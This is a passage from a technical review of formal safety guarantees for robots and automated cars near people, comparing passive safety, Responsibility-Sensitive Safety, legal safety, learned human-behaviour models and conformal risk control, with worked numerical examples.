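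Passive safety also allows a robot to stop in a place where the other party can no longer prevent a crash, which Mitsch and colleagues call going "kamikaze". Suppose a robot is crossing a cycle path at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, while a cyclist approaches at 10 metres per second. If we ignore the decision delay, the condition requires a distance of 11 metres, made up of 1 metre for the robot to stop and 10 metres for the cyclist's travel in the meantime. A robot that brakes just before the distance falls below 11 metres stops just in front of her. If she needs a second to react and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, she needs 20 metres to stop, so she will hit the robot unless she can swerve. The robot still satisfies passive safety because it is at rest when she hits it.

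Passive friendly safety rules this out. It requires two more facts about the person, a minimum braking rate $b_H$ and a maximum reaction time $t_H$, and adds her own stopping distance to the separation:

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + V\,\frac{v}{b} + \frac{V^2}{2b_H} + t_H V + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\,(v+V)\right).$$

For the cyclist this adds 20 metres, which makes 31. When the robot comes to rest she still has room to stop.

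Indoor spaces may not have this extra room. If the person in the corridor walks at up to 1 metre per second, reacts within half a second and slows at 1 metre per second squared, she needs another metre to stop. The robot's top speed in the corridor then falls from 0.77 to about 0.13 metres per second, and it cannot use the doorway at all. These values are probably too pessimistic for somebody on foot, who can stop in a step or so, but they show that where and how fast the robot can move depends heavily on accurate estimates.

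The theorem guarantees that once the robot has stopped, the person can stop without a collision, but not that she will. Passive friendly safety therefore needs only an assumption about her abilities. A designer who wants to conclude that there will be no collision must also assume that she tries to stop. Inala and colleagues include this in their model by assuming that she takes some evasive action when no plan of hers assures safety.

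A robot's progress has to be proved separately from its safety. Mitsch and colleagues showed that a robot can cross an intersection in front of or behind another vehicle, but they had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, because otherwise it could park in the intersection forever. The safety proof needs an upper limit on the other vehicle's speed instead.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

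A guarantee that the robot will be at rest at the moment of impact is not very reassuring on a motorway, but a guarantee that it will never be in a crash is impossible. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car closely surrounded by other vehicles, any of which could swerve into it without the car being able to prevent the crash. This situation arises on every busy motorway, so a car that had to avoid it could not drive at all.

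Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the company Mobileye, is meant to ensure that the robot car never causes an accident. It expresses one interpretation of the legal duty of care in formulas. It starts from five rules that most drivers would accept: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something that others give you, be careful where you cannot see, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

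*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each formal rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The proper response is a way of driving that keeps the car safe if it begins while the condition still holds. The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds, so it can use present information to assess its future safety.

The best-known condition is the safe distance behind another car. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. The rear car has a response time $\rho$, during which it may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$, and afterwards it brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min}}$. The front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max}}$. The safe distance is then

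$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max}}}\right\}.$$

In one example, two cars are travelling at 10 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8.

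- In the response time the rear car covers 10 + 1 = 11 metres and reaches 12 metres per second.
- It then brakes to a stop in 12²/8 = 18 metres.
- The front car stops in 10²/16 = 6.25 metres.

The safe distance is 11 + 18 − 6.25 = 22.75 metres. If the response time is 0.3 seconds, which Hasuo gives as a sample value, the distance drops to about 10.9 metres.

The formula compares only the stopping points, which leaves open whether the cars could collide before they stop. Hasuo's proof rules this out. It assumes that $a_{\text{min}}$ is smaller than $a_{\text{max}}$, so the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Once the rear car is faster, it therefore stays faster until it stops. The distance between the cars may grow at first, but after that it can only shrink, so it is smallest at either the start or the end, and the formula covers both.

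#### The claim that nobody crashes if everyone complies

RSS gives duties to both cars. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must keep its acceleration within the limit during the response time and then brake at $a_{\text{min}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max}}$. Similar rules cover sideways distance, oncoming traffic and junctions.

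Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user complies, there are no collisions. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. When they first become too close in both directions, they have not yet collided, and the distance that has just become unsafe is still large enough for the proper response to work, because the formula defines a safe distance that way. If both cars respond properly, they either return to a safe distance or stop closing in on each other, without touching on the way. The same argument applies each time they get too close again, so the two cars never collide.

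The proof treats cars in pairs, which works only if a car's duties towards different neighbours never conflict. On a road where all lanes run the same way, each duty limits how much the car may accelerate in some direction, so the car can meet all of them by obeying the strictest limit in each direction. This would no longer hold if a front car also had to speed up a little whenever someone approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead.

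RSS needs further assumptions about what the robot cannot see. A building may hide a fast car on the main road, and if the robot had to allow for any speed, it could never pull out. RSS therefore lets it assume a speed limit for hidden vehicles. The robot may also assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that car instead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, the robot may hit the stationary vehicle even though it followed every rule. The driver who swerved is not part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the collision may have no clearly responsible party. Somebody broke a rule, so the collision is consistent with the claim that there are no accidents when everyone follows the rules, but it contradicts the claim that one of the colliding parties is always responsible.

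#### How much the claim is worth

Hasuo thinks it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, since other vehicles, particularly those with human drivers, may not follow the rules. At 30 metres per second, with the other values as before, the safe distance is about 70 metres for a response time of 0.3 seconds and about 103 metres for a response time of 1 second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres at this speed. With these values, many ordinary drivers therefore do not comply, which supports Hasuo's view.

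Drivers who follow too closely also endanger others. If the driver ahead of the robot hits something solid, her car stops much more abruptly than any brakes could manage, so the robot's safe distance may be too short.

The robot cannot measure the brakes of the car in front, so it has to assume a value for $a_{\text{max}}$. A higher value protects the robot if that car brakes harder, but the robot must then keep a longer distance. As $a_{\text{max}}$ grows without limit, the robot has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and at 10 metres per second it must keep a distance of 29 metres instead of 22.75. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what one driver may expect of another.

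The rules require the robot to do more than avoid blame. If another driver fails to respond properly and the robot can find a manoeuvre that would prevent the crash, the robot must carry it out, provided that this breaks no duty towards anyone else. To find such a manoeuvre, the robot assumes the other driver will continue as before. The same forecast failed for Leung and colleagues when the human-driven car curved into the robot's lane, but here it is used only to add protection once the main guarantee no longer holds.

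A theorem supports the safe distance, but as Hasuo says, the argument that a car has behaved responsibly if it keeps that distance is informal, because the five principles have no formal definition.

### Legal safety

RSS replaces traffic law with a short list of principles, whereas legal safety, which Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff set out in 2020, uses the law itself. The robot predicts every lawful behaviour of the other road users and always keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready, which it can follow if it finds no better one. This is meant to guarantee that it will not collide with anyone who behaves lawfully.

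For each moment in the near future, set-based prediction computes an over-approximation of all the places another vehicle could occupy without breaking the rules in the model or the limits of physics. An oncoming car on a two-lane road could physically be in the robot's lane within a second or so, and a planner that uses the worst-case human model might never pass it. Under the assumption that the car obeys the law and stays in its own lane, the robot's lane is free.

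Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use these ideas to check a planner in which a language model proposes manoeuvres. Let $\mathcal{O}_k$ be the area that other road users may occupy at time step $k$. The program computes the set $\mathcal{R}_k$ of states that the robot car can reach by then without overlapping any of these areas and without breaking the rules in the model. A manoeuvre passes if

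$$\mathcal{R}_k \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } h,$$

where $h$ is the number of steps the program looks ahead. If the set becomes empty at some step, the manoeuvre leads to a dead end.

The check covers only a few seconds, so the fail-safe trajectory must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still or following the car ahead under a cruise controller proven correct. The car keeps its current fail-safe trajectory until it has another.

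Over-approximation is cautious for the other road users, because it can only add places where they might be. It is not cautious for the robot car. Lin and colleagues cannot compute the car's exact reachable set, so $\mathcal{R}_k$ is also an over-approximation and may contain states that the car could never reach. An empty $\mathcal{R}_k$ therefore proves that the manoeuvre is impossible, but the manoeuvre may also be impossible when the set is non-empty. The planner still has to find an actual trajectory inside the set, and if it cannot, the car relies on the fail-safe trajectory.

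#### What the tests covered

In one example, the car was approaching traffic lights on a German urban road at 7.7 metres per second, with an instruction to drive faster. The language model, GPT-4o, suggested three manoeuvres in order of preference. The first, accelerating into the right-hand lane, failed because the vehicle ahead would have taken up all the space, leaving the reachable set empty after 2.4 seconds. Moving right at constant speed also failed. Slowing down in the same lane passed, even against the set-based prediction.

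It then failed the legal check. The car was going too fast to stop smoothly if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, so it could have obeyed the rule on safe distance only by breaking the rule against braking abruptly without a reason. The car therefore switched to its fail-safe trajectory and stopped. Under the formal version of the braking rule, following a fail-safe trajectory counts as a reason for braking hard.

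Lin and colleagues also ran 800 urban scenarios from recorded traffic. On average, at least one of the model's top three suggestions passed the check in 99.8 per cent of cases, rising to 100 per cent when the fail-safe trajectory was included. These runs looked only about one second ahead and compared the car's options with the paths that the other vehicles took in the recording. A usable manoeuvre was nearly always available under those conditions, but this is little evidence that one would have been available against every lawful behaviour.

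This test also omitted the traffic rules, because many of the recorded human drivers broke them. That is a problem for an approach that relies on other people obeying the law. If someone breaks a rule, her movement may fall outside the predicted set, and the safety guarantee no longer applies. A designer can remove the rules that people often break, but each removal enlarges the predicted sets. Removing every rule leaves only the physical limits on movement, which is the worst-case human model.

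The predicted sets also grow with time, even when everyone obeys the rules. In simulated motorway driving, Lin and colleagues looked 3 seconds ahead when they predicted a single most likely path for each vehicle, but only 1.6 seconds ahead when they used set-based prediction.

#### Turning law into formulas

Someone has to translate the law into a formula first, and the law leaves much unspecified. The German rule on following distance says that the gap must generally be "large enough" for a driver to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Lin and colleagues turn this into a formula much like the one in RSS, but without any acceleration during the reaction time. For the two cars at 10 metres per second, with the same reaction time and braking rates, it gives 16.25 metres instead of 22.75, a difference of more than a car's length. Both are reasonable readings of the rule.

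*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning for Automated Driving* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys this work. Encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers usually start with a part of it, such as the rules for motorways. Rules also conflict in practice, as when a driver has to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. One remedy is a rulebook, which ranks the rules so that the car breaks the least important one. This seems sensible for the robot's own behaviour but is more troublesome for predicting other people, because a person may also have good reason to cross the line, and a prediction that excludes every violation will not include her doing so.

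### Who decides what is foreseeable

All these approaches need an authority to decide which behaviour a robot must be ready for. If the assumed speed limit $V$ is too low, it doesn't cover the fastest people, and if the assumed braking limit is too high, the robot has to stay far behind everyone else. If each manufacturer chose its own values, two robots could both count as safe while being designed for different behaviour from the same driver.

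Ordinary traffic law already provides some of this authority. The German rule on following distance establishes that sudden braking by the vehicle ahead is foreseeable, but it doesn't specify how sudden. Regulators have started to put such rules into a form that machines can use. Manas and colleagues report that the US Federal Highway Administration began work in 2021 on a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles.

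Standards bodies are also interested, partly because manufacturers want to know where their liability ends. Hasuo wrote in 2022 that people often advocated RSS in standards work, and he singled out the effort towards IEEE 2846. He added that suitable parameter values depend on the law, local customs and the vehicle. They also change on a wet road, so a regulator would have to publish a rule for choosing them, not just a single list.

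### Comparison with avoiding unsafe states

The approaches differ in what they ask of the person and in who has to supply the details:

| Approach | What the designer assumes about the person | What the designer can promise | What someone must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | She moves no faster than $V$ | The robot is at rest in any collision | Her top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | She can also brake and react within known limits | She has room to stop as well | Her top speed, braking rate and reaction time |
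| RSS | She keeps to the rules on distance, braking and priority | The robot does not cause a collision | Braking rates, response times and priorities, ideally by regulation |
| Legal safety | She obeys the traffic rules in the model | No collision with anyone who obeys them | A formal version of the law |
| Avoiding unsafe states | She avoids unsafe states, allows for one cautious robot action and evades if nothing is sure to work | No collision with anyone who fits this description | The robot's cautious action and her evasive actions |

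RSS mainly specifies acceptable behaviour for the robot, on the assumption that everyone else will behave the same way. Inala and colleagues specify the person's evasive behaviour and assume little about what else she does. This difference matters most when the person has already done something careless.

The driver who follows the robot at 20 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres is far too close under RSS, which requires 56.5 metres at this speed with the values used for the worked example. RSS allows the robot to brake at 8 metres per second squared if something ahead requires it, and the driver is responsible if she then runs into the back of the robot. But she satisfies the assumptions of Inala and colleagues, and their guarantee covers her, as long as she can stay clear of a robot that brakes gradually. A robot that uses their method must therefore avoid getting into a position where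 only an emergency stop would keep it safe.

Their assumptions also cover a driver who cuts in 10 metres ahead of the robot when both are travelling at 10 metres per second. That gap is less than half the safe distance under RSS. But if the robot brakes gradually, she drives away from it, so her plan is safe against the action she has to anticipate. The designer must then rely on the assumption that she will not brake hard straight afterwards, because that would be unsafe if the robot slowed only gently.

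A driver can comply with RSS but violate the assumptions of Inala and colleagues. Suppose the robot is 57 metres behind a car, both are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the robot's backup action is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. RSS allows the driver in front to brake at 8 metres per second squared, which stops her in 25 metres. The robot then has 82 metres in which to stop, but its backup action needs 100. She relied on the robot to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, as RSS entitles her to do. A stronger backup action would make the two approaches more alike, but it would require assuming that the person anticipates harder braking.

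RSS and the assumption that people avoid unsafe states can allow a car to do the same thing near a pedestrian for different reasons. Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the pavement at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car can keep its speed because it has priority, and it is not responsible if she steps out when it is too close to stop. Under the other assumption, the car can keep its speed because she would not step out in front of a car that could not stop in time by braking gradually. Neither guarantee protects her if she has not seen the car. On a residential street, RSS gives her priority, so the car must allow for her stepping out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a standing pedestrian may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slow at the same rate. She would move half a metre, so the car must be able to stay out of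 a circle of that radius around her.

Sensors can check some of the limits assumed on speed and braking, but they cannot show that a person regards a crash as infinitely bad. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor that compares each obstacle's measured speed with the model's limit, $V$, and makes the robot take a fail-safe action, such as stopping, if the obstacle is faster. The designer can also take $V$ from data, for instance from the interval that contains about 95 per cent of observed speeds. The proof does not change, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability, because an obstacle will occasionally exceed $V$.

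## Assumptions learned from how people behave

A designer can set the speed limit $V$, the fastest pedestrian speed the robot must allow for, so that it covers 95 per cent of recorded pedestrians. Researchers have gone much further, using data to forecast where a walker will be in a few seconds or to limit how sharply a driver is assumed to steer during a left turn. Assuming a narrower range of behaviour leaves the robot more room to move, but the guarantee can fail if the next person does something that nobody in the recordings did.

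### Widening the forecast when it fits badly

In the noisily rational model, $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours the best action. Fisac and colleagues reinterpret it as a measure of how well the robot's model fits her behaviour. When the fit is poor, as it was for the people who stepped round the coffee spill, the robot lowers $\beta$, which widens the forecast.

The robot starts with a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$. After every step $u_H$ that it observes, it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance of that step under the value in question:

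$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \propto b(\beta) \times P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta, \theta).$$

The robot then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A value of $\beta$ gains probability if it made the observed step likely. Suppose the robot considers only the values 0.05 and 10, gives them equal probability at first, and sees the person either walk straight towards her goal or take a detour that adds a metre. One detour cuts the probability of $\beta = 10$ from 50 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, while five direct steps in a row raise it only to 97 per cent. Confidence therefore falls much faster than it rises, as a cautious designer would want. The forecast averages the predictions for all the values, weighted by their probabilities. Older observations gradually lose influence, so confidence can recover.

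The spill was one of three set-ups, with 48 recorded walks in all. In the spill set-up, the drone that adjusted $\beta$ also reached its goal sooner than the drones with a fixed value. Without the spill, all three versions did about equally well. In the third set-up, people walked to two known places and then back to the start, which the model did not include as a destination. The distances were similar, but the adaptive drone arrived several seconds earlier.

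The safety claim combines a worst-case calculation for the robot with a probabilistic one for the person. The first gives a box around the drone's planned position that the drone never leaves, provided that disturbances such as wind stay within known limits. The second gives the probability, at each future moment $\tau$, that the person is in $\mathcal{H}(x_R^\tau)$, the set of places where she could touch a drone somewhere in that box. The risk of a whole path is the probability of a collision at any moment along it. That takes too long to compute, so Fisac and colleagues use the riskiest single moment:

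$$P_{\text{coll}} \approx \max_{\tau} P\big(x_H^\tau \in \mathcal{H}(x_R^\tau)\big).$$

This is a lower bound on the path's total risk. A path with three moments that each carry a 0.9 per cent risk passes the 1 per cent test, though its total risk could be as high as 2.7 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, and rely on frequent replanning to catch a rising risk in time.

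Even the widest forecast, at $\beta = 0$, covers much less space than the worst-case human model. At this setting the person picks every step at random, so her steps mostly cancel out. After 100 random steps of 10 centimetres she will typically be about a metre from where she began, whereas walking straight would have taken her 10 metres. The forecast therefore gives a very low probability to a person walking straight towards an unknown destination, although each replanning starts from her new position.

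A designer can also improve the model itself. In driving experiments with a traffic light that might turn red, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* fitted a model that allows for distorted judgements of risk. In the fitted model, drivers overestimated the chance of a red light, and the model predicted their suboptimal choices better than the noisily rational model did. Such a model accounts only for the kinds of distortion that its designer thought to include.

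### Learned limits on a driver's controls

Backward reachability protects the robot against every action the person could physically take. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, keep the calculation but shrink the range of actions. They took about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turning rate from forecasts of traffic at a T-junction and a roundabout, and sorted them into six driving modes: slowing down, holding steady, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. The range for each mode is a rectangle drawn through its outermost points.

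The method computes a value function $V_i$ in advance for each mode $i$, and another that uses the full physical range for drivers who fit no mode. On the road, the robot forecasts the other car's path, identifies the mode and looks up $V_i$. If the value is zero or less, an evasive controller takes over. The hostile driver in the calculation has fewer options within a mode than in the full range, so $V_i$ is never lower than the full-range value, and the set of states to avoid is never larger.

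Safety is certain, given an accurate model of the cars, for as long as the driver's controls stay inside the rectangle. To allow for the chance that they don't, Li and colleagues state the guarantee as a probability:

$$p_{\text{safety}} = p_{\text{predict}} \times p_{\text{mode}}.$$

The first factor is the probability that the predictor gives to the forecast path, and the second is the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. When an action lies inside two rectangles, the classifier weights each mode by the inverse of the distance to that rectangle's nearest edge, so distances of 0.1 and 0.3 give weights of 75 and 25 per cent. These weights come from geometry and don't measure how often drivers keep within a mode's range, so the product is hard to interpret as a frequency of safe encounters.

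Drivers also change modes. A position that is safe beside a car holding steady may already be too close if the car starts to turn, and the construction does not prevent the robot from being there when the mode changes.

Li and colleagues simulated six cases, each with 10 or 20 starting positions for the robot car. They counted 55 approaches to within a metre when the robot had no evasive controller, 4 when it used the learned ranges and 2 when it used the full range. In five of the six cases the learned ranges kept the robot closer to its planned path, and in one roundabout case they cut the average deviation by more than a third. In the sixth case the robot swerved away from an oncoming car towards the kerb, and a separate controller for avoiding kerbs then pushed it so far off course that it lost its path.

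In all these runs the other car did exactly what the predictor had forecast, so the comparison measures how much room a correct forecast adds but does not test what happens when the forecast is wrong.

The learned ranges also don't account for how a driver responds to the robot. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a model of who gives way. A learned predictor supplies the driver's likely path. The model then treats her as either a follower, who chooses her acceleration in response to the robot's current plan, or a leader, who expects the robot to adapt to her. In both roles, she is assumed to be noisily rational with a learned reward function.

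The robot updates the probability of each role as it watches the person accelerate and brake. It uses these probabilities to compute a probability for each of 200 acceleration profiles over the next two seconds. Each profile has its own precomputed set of states to avoid. Starting with the most likely profile, the robot combines these sets until the included profiles have a total probability of at least 0.9.

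Tian and colleagues compared the methods on 15 recorded encounters at a roundabout, all of which had ended safely. The full-range method classified all 15 as unsafe, Li and colleagues' method classified 9 as unsafe, and the negotiation-aware method classified 4 as unsafe. In one encounter, the driver was giving way and stopped 6 metres from the robot, but the first two methods still stopped the robot.

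Since none of the encounters was dangerous, the count measures only false alarms, and a monitor that never intervened would have scored best. The evidence that the new method preserves safety is weaker. In the four encounters it flagged, the shortest time to collision averaged 2.4 seconds, and an encounter typically counts as dangerous when that time is below 2 seconds. The method leaves out profiles to which its model assigns a low probability, which could include a driver who seems to yield and then accelerates.

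### A margin below the best response

Limits on a driver's controls do not describe her reasons for using them. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, start from a learned reward function and allow for it to be somewhat wrong. In their example, a robot car changes lanes because its model predicts that the driver in the next lane will keep clear for her own safety. If she follows a slightly different path, the two cars may collide.

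The learned reward is a weighted sum of five features: distance to the edge of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, heading, speed and distance to other vehicles. Let $\hat{R}$ be the learned total over the planning horizon and $R$ the driver's true total, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If $u^*$ is her best sequence of actions under $R$, and $\hat{u}$ the best under $\hat{R}$, then

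$$\hat{R}(u^*) \ge R(u^*) - \delta \ge R(\hat{u}) - \delta \ge \hat{R}(\hat{u}) - 2\delta.$$

Her actions always score within $2\delta$ of the best possible score under the learned reward function. The designer can therefore search through sequences of actions, which is much easier than searching through every reward function she might have. Sadigh and colleagues use an optimiser to look for a sequence that makes the robot fail, and for the value of $\delta$ at which failure becomes possible. If the best response scores 10 and the best-scoring response that causes a crash scores 7, a crash becomes possible at $\delta = 1.5$.

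This bounded suboptimality rules out some actions entirely, whereas the noisily rational model gives every action some probability. A planner that avoids a crash under every action sequence within the margin is certain to be safe around any driver whose reward function is within $\delta$ of the learned one. Finding a sequence that causes a crash shows that the planner lacks this guarantee, but failing to find one proves safety only if the search is exhaustive. The guarantee also depends on the value of $\delta$, which Sadigh and colleagues estimate from experiments in which people answer queries chosen by an algorithm.

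The learned reward gives a crash a finite penalty, because the feature for distance to other vehicles is a bell-shaped function with a limited height, so a large enough $\delta$ always allows a crash. No finite $\delta$ would allow one under the infinite penalty that Inala and colleagues assume. But their assumption permits any safe behaviour, however odd, while a small $\delta$ can exclude a driver who stops for no reason on an empty motorway.

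### Calibrating the margin on past errors

A robot can use a poor forecast safely if it knows how large the errors usually are. Conformal methods turn a record of past errors into a safety margin without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, combine such a method with a control barrier function, which is a function $h$ that is zero or more in safe states and that the robot must not let fall too fast. If robot and person must stay at least a metre apart, $h$ can be the squared distance minus 1, with the condition

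$$\dot{h}(x) + h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. At 2 metres $h$ is 3, so the two may approach each other at up to 0.75 metres per second. At 1.1 metres the limit is about 0.1, and the distance never drops below a metre.

Let $B$ be the left-hand side of the condition, less a small allowance for the time between decisions. It depends on the person's next move, so the robot can compute only a predicted value, $\hat{B}$. Gonzales and colleagues simulate encounters in which they know both values, and define the loss for a margin $\lambda$ as the amount by which the error exceeds it:

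$$L(\lambda) = \max\{0,\ |B - \hat{B}| - \lambda\}.$$

They then choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which the weighted average loss, plus a correction for limited data, is at most a chosen level $\alpha$. This keeps the expected loss in new encounters below $\alpha + D$, where $D$ measures how far behaviour has drifted from the calibration data.

To obtain a probability, they use Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that cannot be negative exceeds a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. If the robot acts only when $\hat{B}$ is at least $\lambda + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = (\alpha + D)/\gamma$, then

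$$\Pr\big(h(x_{k+1}) \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \gamma.$$

The extra margin can be restrictive. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both at 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is at least 1. Even if $\lambda$ were zero, the permitted approach speed at 2 metres would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 metres per second, and any distance below 1.41 metres would have to increase.

The theorem requires the prediction errors to have an upper limit. The calibration data must also resemble what the robot will meet. Ordinary conformal methods need exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information, but each moment of an encounter depends on the one before. To deal with this, Gonzales and colleagues give recent data more weight and include $D$, which is hard to compute but which they expect to be small if behaviour changes gradually.

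Even when these conditions hold, the probability is an average over situations. A robot could meet a 99 per cent guarantee and still be regularly unsafe around one person in a hundred. The guarantee also covers only one time step. In the experiments, a step lasts 0.1 seconds and a head-on encounter lasts 80 steps. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure during the encounter would be 55 per cent. Without independence, it could be as high as 80 per cent.

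Gonzales and colleagues simulated 100 head-on encounters with one person, and 500 runs in crowds whose members moved according to a model trained on recorded pedestrians. A small neural network adjusted $\lambda$ to the situation.

| Safety margin | Collisions, one person | Goal reached, one person | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
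| Fixed | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted to the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin is clearly the best compromise, but the robot still broke the safety condition at a rate of 15 per cent with one person and 53.2 per cent in crowds. Gonzales and colleagues concede that the margin misses the 99 per cent target, which they attribute to errors in the network. They add that the results would be worse if people's behaviour changed after calibration. People can be expected to behave differently around the robot, because the recorded pedestrians had no robot to react to.

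### Where probability enters

All these methods use data, but they differ in what remains certain:

| Method | What is certain, given an accurate model of the vehicles | What holds only with some probability |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-aware prediction | The robot stays within its box | The person stays out of the way |
| Prediction-based reachability | No collision while the driver's controls stay in the learned range | The driver stays in that range |
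| Negotiation-aware reachability | No collision with a driver who follows an included profile on the predicted path | She follows one of those profiles |
| Bounded suboptimality | No collision if the true reward is within $\delta$ of the learned one and the search was exhaustive | The estimate of $\delta$ is large enough |
| Conformal risk control | Nothing about any single encounter | Each time step ends in a safe state |

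If a planner is guaranteed to be safe as long as drivers stay within the learned range of behaviour, an investigator can conclude after a crash that either the driver left that range or something else in the model was wrong. A claim of 99 per cent safety would not allow this conclusion, because one collision is consistent with it.

### One failure in a hundred million

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that such percentages are useless for cars. The lowest failure probability they found in earlier work of this kind was 0.001. If that applies to every ten seconds of driving, the car fails about once in three hours. They estimate from US accident data that the figure for human drivers is below $10^{-7}$, and they think a safety-critical robot needs $10^{-8}$ or less, which is about one failure in 30 years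 of continuous driving.

To test whether learned models can reach such numbers, they used highD, a set of vehicle tracks that drones recorded above German motorways. They cut the tracks into ten-second pieces. Each model received the first two seconds of a piece and the positions of the surrounding cars, and had to output a region that would contain the remaining eight seconds of the track with a chosen probability.

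Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the test easy. For every test case, the training data contained tracks that stayed within 2 feet of the test track for the first two seconds. They also gave the models the lane the driver was heading for. Because a robot replans often, they counted only errors in the next two seconds. They then compared how often drivers left the region with how often they were expected to.

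A bell curve worked acceptably for probabilities down to 0.01. Below that, its predictions of rare events were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four bell curves did not help. The noisily rational model reduces to a bell curve in this setting, so it has the same problem. At about $10^{-7}$, the predicted region extended into the neighbouring lanes, so a robot that stayed out of it could hardly drive alongside another car.

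They also tried quantile regression, which draws a region around a given share of the recorded tracks and assumes no particular curve. It did much better than the bell curve for probabilities above 0.1, but became unreliable as the probability fell. Accurately estimating a probability ten times smaller took ten times as much data. If this trend holds, reaching $10^{-8}$ would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

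The figure is rough because it is a long extrapolation. But the trend is supported by a theorem from learning theory, which shows that the data any method needs must grow at least in proportion to one over the failure probability. Estimating how often a one-in-a-million event happens takes well over a million observations.

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates through redundancy. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues point out that this works only if the failures are independent, which is a fair assumption for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. If a driver does something unprecedented, all the predictors are likely to be wrong at once.

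One weakness in their argument is that the robot may still brake or swerve after a driver leaves the predicted region. A car whose forecast fails once in 10,000 times could therefore crash far less often than that. Fisac and colleagues make a similar point about replanning. However, estimating how often the robot recovers requires data on what drivers do just after leaving the predicted region, and those data are even scarcer. The target of $10^{-8}$ also comes from road traffic, and a higher one might be acceptable for a light, slow drone.

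Conformal methods avoid half of the objection because they don't depend on the shape of the distribution. They still need the data, and the weighting that protects against drift makes that need harder to meet. In the method of Gonzales and colleagues, the correction for limited data is the largest possible loss divided by the total weight plus one. If each observation counts $\rho$ times as much as the one after it, that divisor can never exceed $1/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.99$ and a largest loss of 1, $\alpha$ cannot go below 0.01, however many encounters they simulate. For $\alpha$ to reach $10^{-8}$, $\rho$ would have to be so close to 1 that 100 million observations counted almost equally, which would remove most of the protection against drift.

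### Using forecasts without relying on them for safety

A robot can benefit from a learned forecast of a person's movements without relying on it for safety. *HumanHalo* (Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2025) does this with a drone that flies close to people. The forecast affects only the drone's objective, such as staying in front of a person as she walks. The safety constraint uses her observed posture and fixed limits on how fast her body can move and accelerate.

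Let $\mathcal{R}_k^R(u_0)$ be the positions the drone could reach $k$ steps from now if its next action is $u_0$, and $\mathcal{R}_k^H$ the positions that some part of her body could occupy by then. The constraint is

$$\mathcal{R}_k^R(u_0) \not\subseteq \mathcal{R}_k^H \quad \text{for every } k \text{ up to the horizon.}$$

The two sets may overlap as long as her set does not contain the drone's whole set, because the drone can then choose a place she cannot reach. This condition is much less restrictive than keeping the drone out of her reachable set.

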